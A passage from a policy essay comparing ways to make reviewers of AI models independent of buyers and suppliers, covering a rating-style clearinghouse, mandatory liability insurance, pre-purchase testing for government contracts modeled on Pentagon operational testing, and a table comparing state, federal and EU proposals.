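The United States has considered a clearinghouse before. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, so that issuers could no longer shop for a good rating. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up the board. A weaker version exists in financial auditing. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund a public board that inspects audit firms, but each company's audit committee still hires the company's auditor.

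An AI clearinghouse would have few assessors to assign at first, and some would have worked for the developers they might review. If the General Services Administration ran it, an agency that negotiates prices with developers would also choose their assessors. A public board with fixed terms and its own fee income would be safer, as long as buying agencies had no seats on it. Outsiders could then see who picked the assessor and why.

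### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer pays claims with its own capital, so it can lose heavily if its review is too lenient. It can charge more to cover a risky model or refuse to cover it, and has no stake in the customer's launch date.

The incentive is strongest for harms that are common, traceable and smaller than the policy limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and the policy covers $500 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year for the public but $500,000 for the insurer. The insurer will not pay for a $2 million test that would remove the danger, even though the test costs less than the public's expected loss in a single year. Insurers also set prices largely from past claims, and catastrophic AI accidents have too short a history for that.

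AI suppliers may face less liability when their customer is the government. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over a product's design. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. Courts have not settled how far this protection covers AI models. Where it does, the buyer's approval could reduce the damages an insurer might have to pay. A 1958 law also lets the Pentagon promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work.

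A legislature that relies on insurers would have to decide whether suppliers stay liable after a public body approves their safety plans. Insurance would work better for civilian purchases than for classified ones, because victims of classified systems may never learn what caused the harm.

### Testing before the government buys

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in June 2026 that a qualified third party should test the most capable models before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Xinhua reported that OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do.

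A narrower law could apply only to government sales. It would bar agencies from signing a contract for a powerful model until a body whose own staff do not use the model had tested the version the agency would receive. The review would happen before the agency came to depend on the model, when it could still easily refuse, and would cover special versions such as the Pentagon's. Such a law would also need less political agreement than a rule for every sale, because a legislature can set conditions on what the government buys.

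The Pentagon already works under a similar rule for major weapons programs, which by law may not go beyond a limited first production run until they have completed operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, oversees the testing and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Acquisition officials can't rewrite the director's reports before they are delivered. The contractor's employees may not help run the tests, except in roles they would also have once the weapon is deployed.

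The arrangement gives the tester access to the product and protects it from the program office, but not from the secretary. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth cut the testing office to 46 staff, about half its earlier size. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere, which may have been partly true, but the law still required the testing, and fewer people were left to oversee it. A tester for AI would need protection for its budget as well as its report.

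The law would also need a rule for updates. Testing every small change would leave agencies using old models, some with known security holes. The law could require a full test for a new model or a weakened safeguard, and a short one for any other change. Agencies will sometimes need a product immediately, so the law should allow waivers. Someone outside the buying agency should grant each waiver, set an end date and publish at least the fact that it exists. A trial with few users would let staff learn about a product without making the product hard to refuse.

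### The designs side by side

For the proposals, the table gives the version that would separate the reviewer most clearly from both the buyer and the supplier.

| Design | Who approves | Who buys | Who appoints and pays the reviewer | Who can overrule the reviewer | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recusal rules | Another official in the same agency | The same agency | The agency | The agency head | Some waivers, often on request |
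| California's N-5-26 | State departments, under rules the governor adopts | State departments | The state, though vendors attest for themselves | The governor | Left to later rules |
| June 2026 federal order | Nobody, as review is voluntary | Federal agencies | The federal government | The White House | No CAISSI assessments since June |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | The Pentagon judges suppliers' reports | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | The defense secretary | Reports go to the Pentagon |
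| EU rules on police biometrics, outside assessment | A data protection authority or equivalent | Police | The state, with legal protection for the authority | Courts | The system's register entry is closed to the public |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody, as audits are voluntary | Anyone, including the state | The developer | The state can remove the auditor | A registry and the criteria for verifiers |
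| Illinois' SB 315 | Nobody, as the auditor only reports compliance | Anyone | The developer | Nobody, though the attorney general can read the report | A high-level summary |
| Federal draft on licensed verifiers | Nobody, as the verifier reports to the testing center | Anyone, including federal agencies | The developer | The center can suspend the license | Combined findings |
| White House accord | The company, with its board committee overseeing | Anyone, including federal agencies | The company | The company's board | Left to the company |
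| Clearinghouse | An assigned assessor | Anyone | An independent board, from developers' fees | The board, after a repeat check | Assessor's name and review |
| Mandatory insurance | An insurer, by offering cover | Anyone | The developer pays a premium | Another insurer can offer cover | Whether the model has cover |
| Testing before government sales | A tester with no users | Government agencies | The legislature, through a protected budget | An outside official, by a waiver with an end date | Results without dangerous details, and all waivers |
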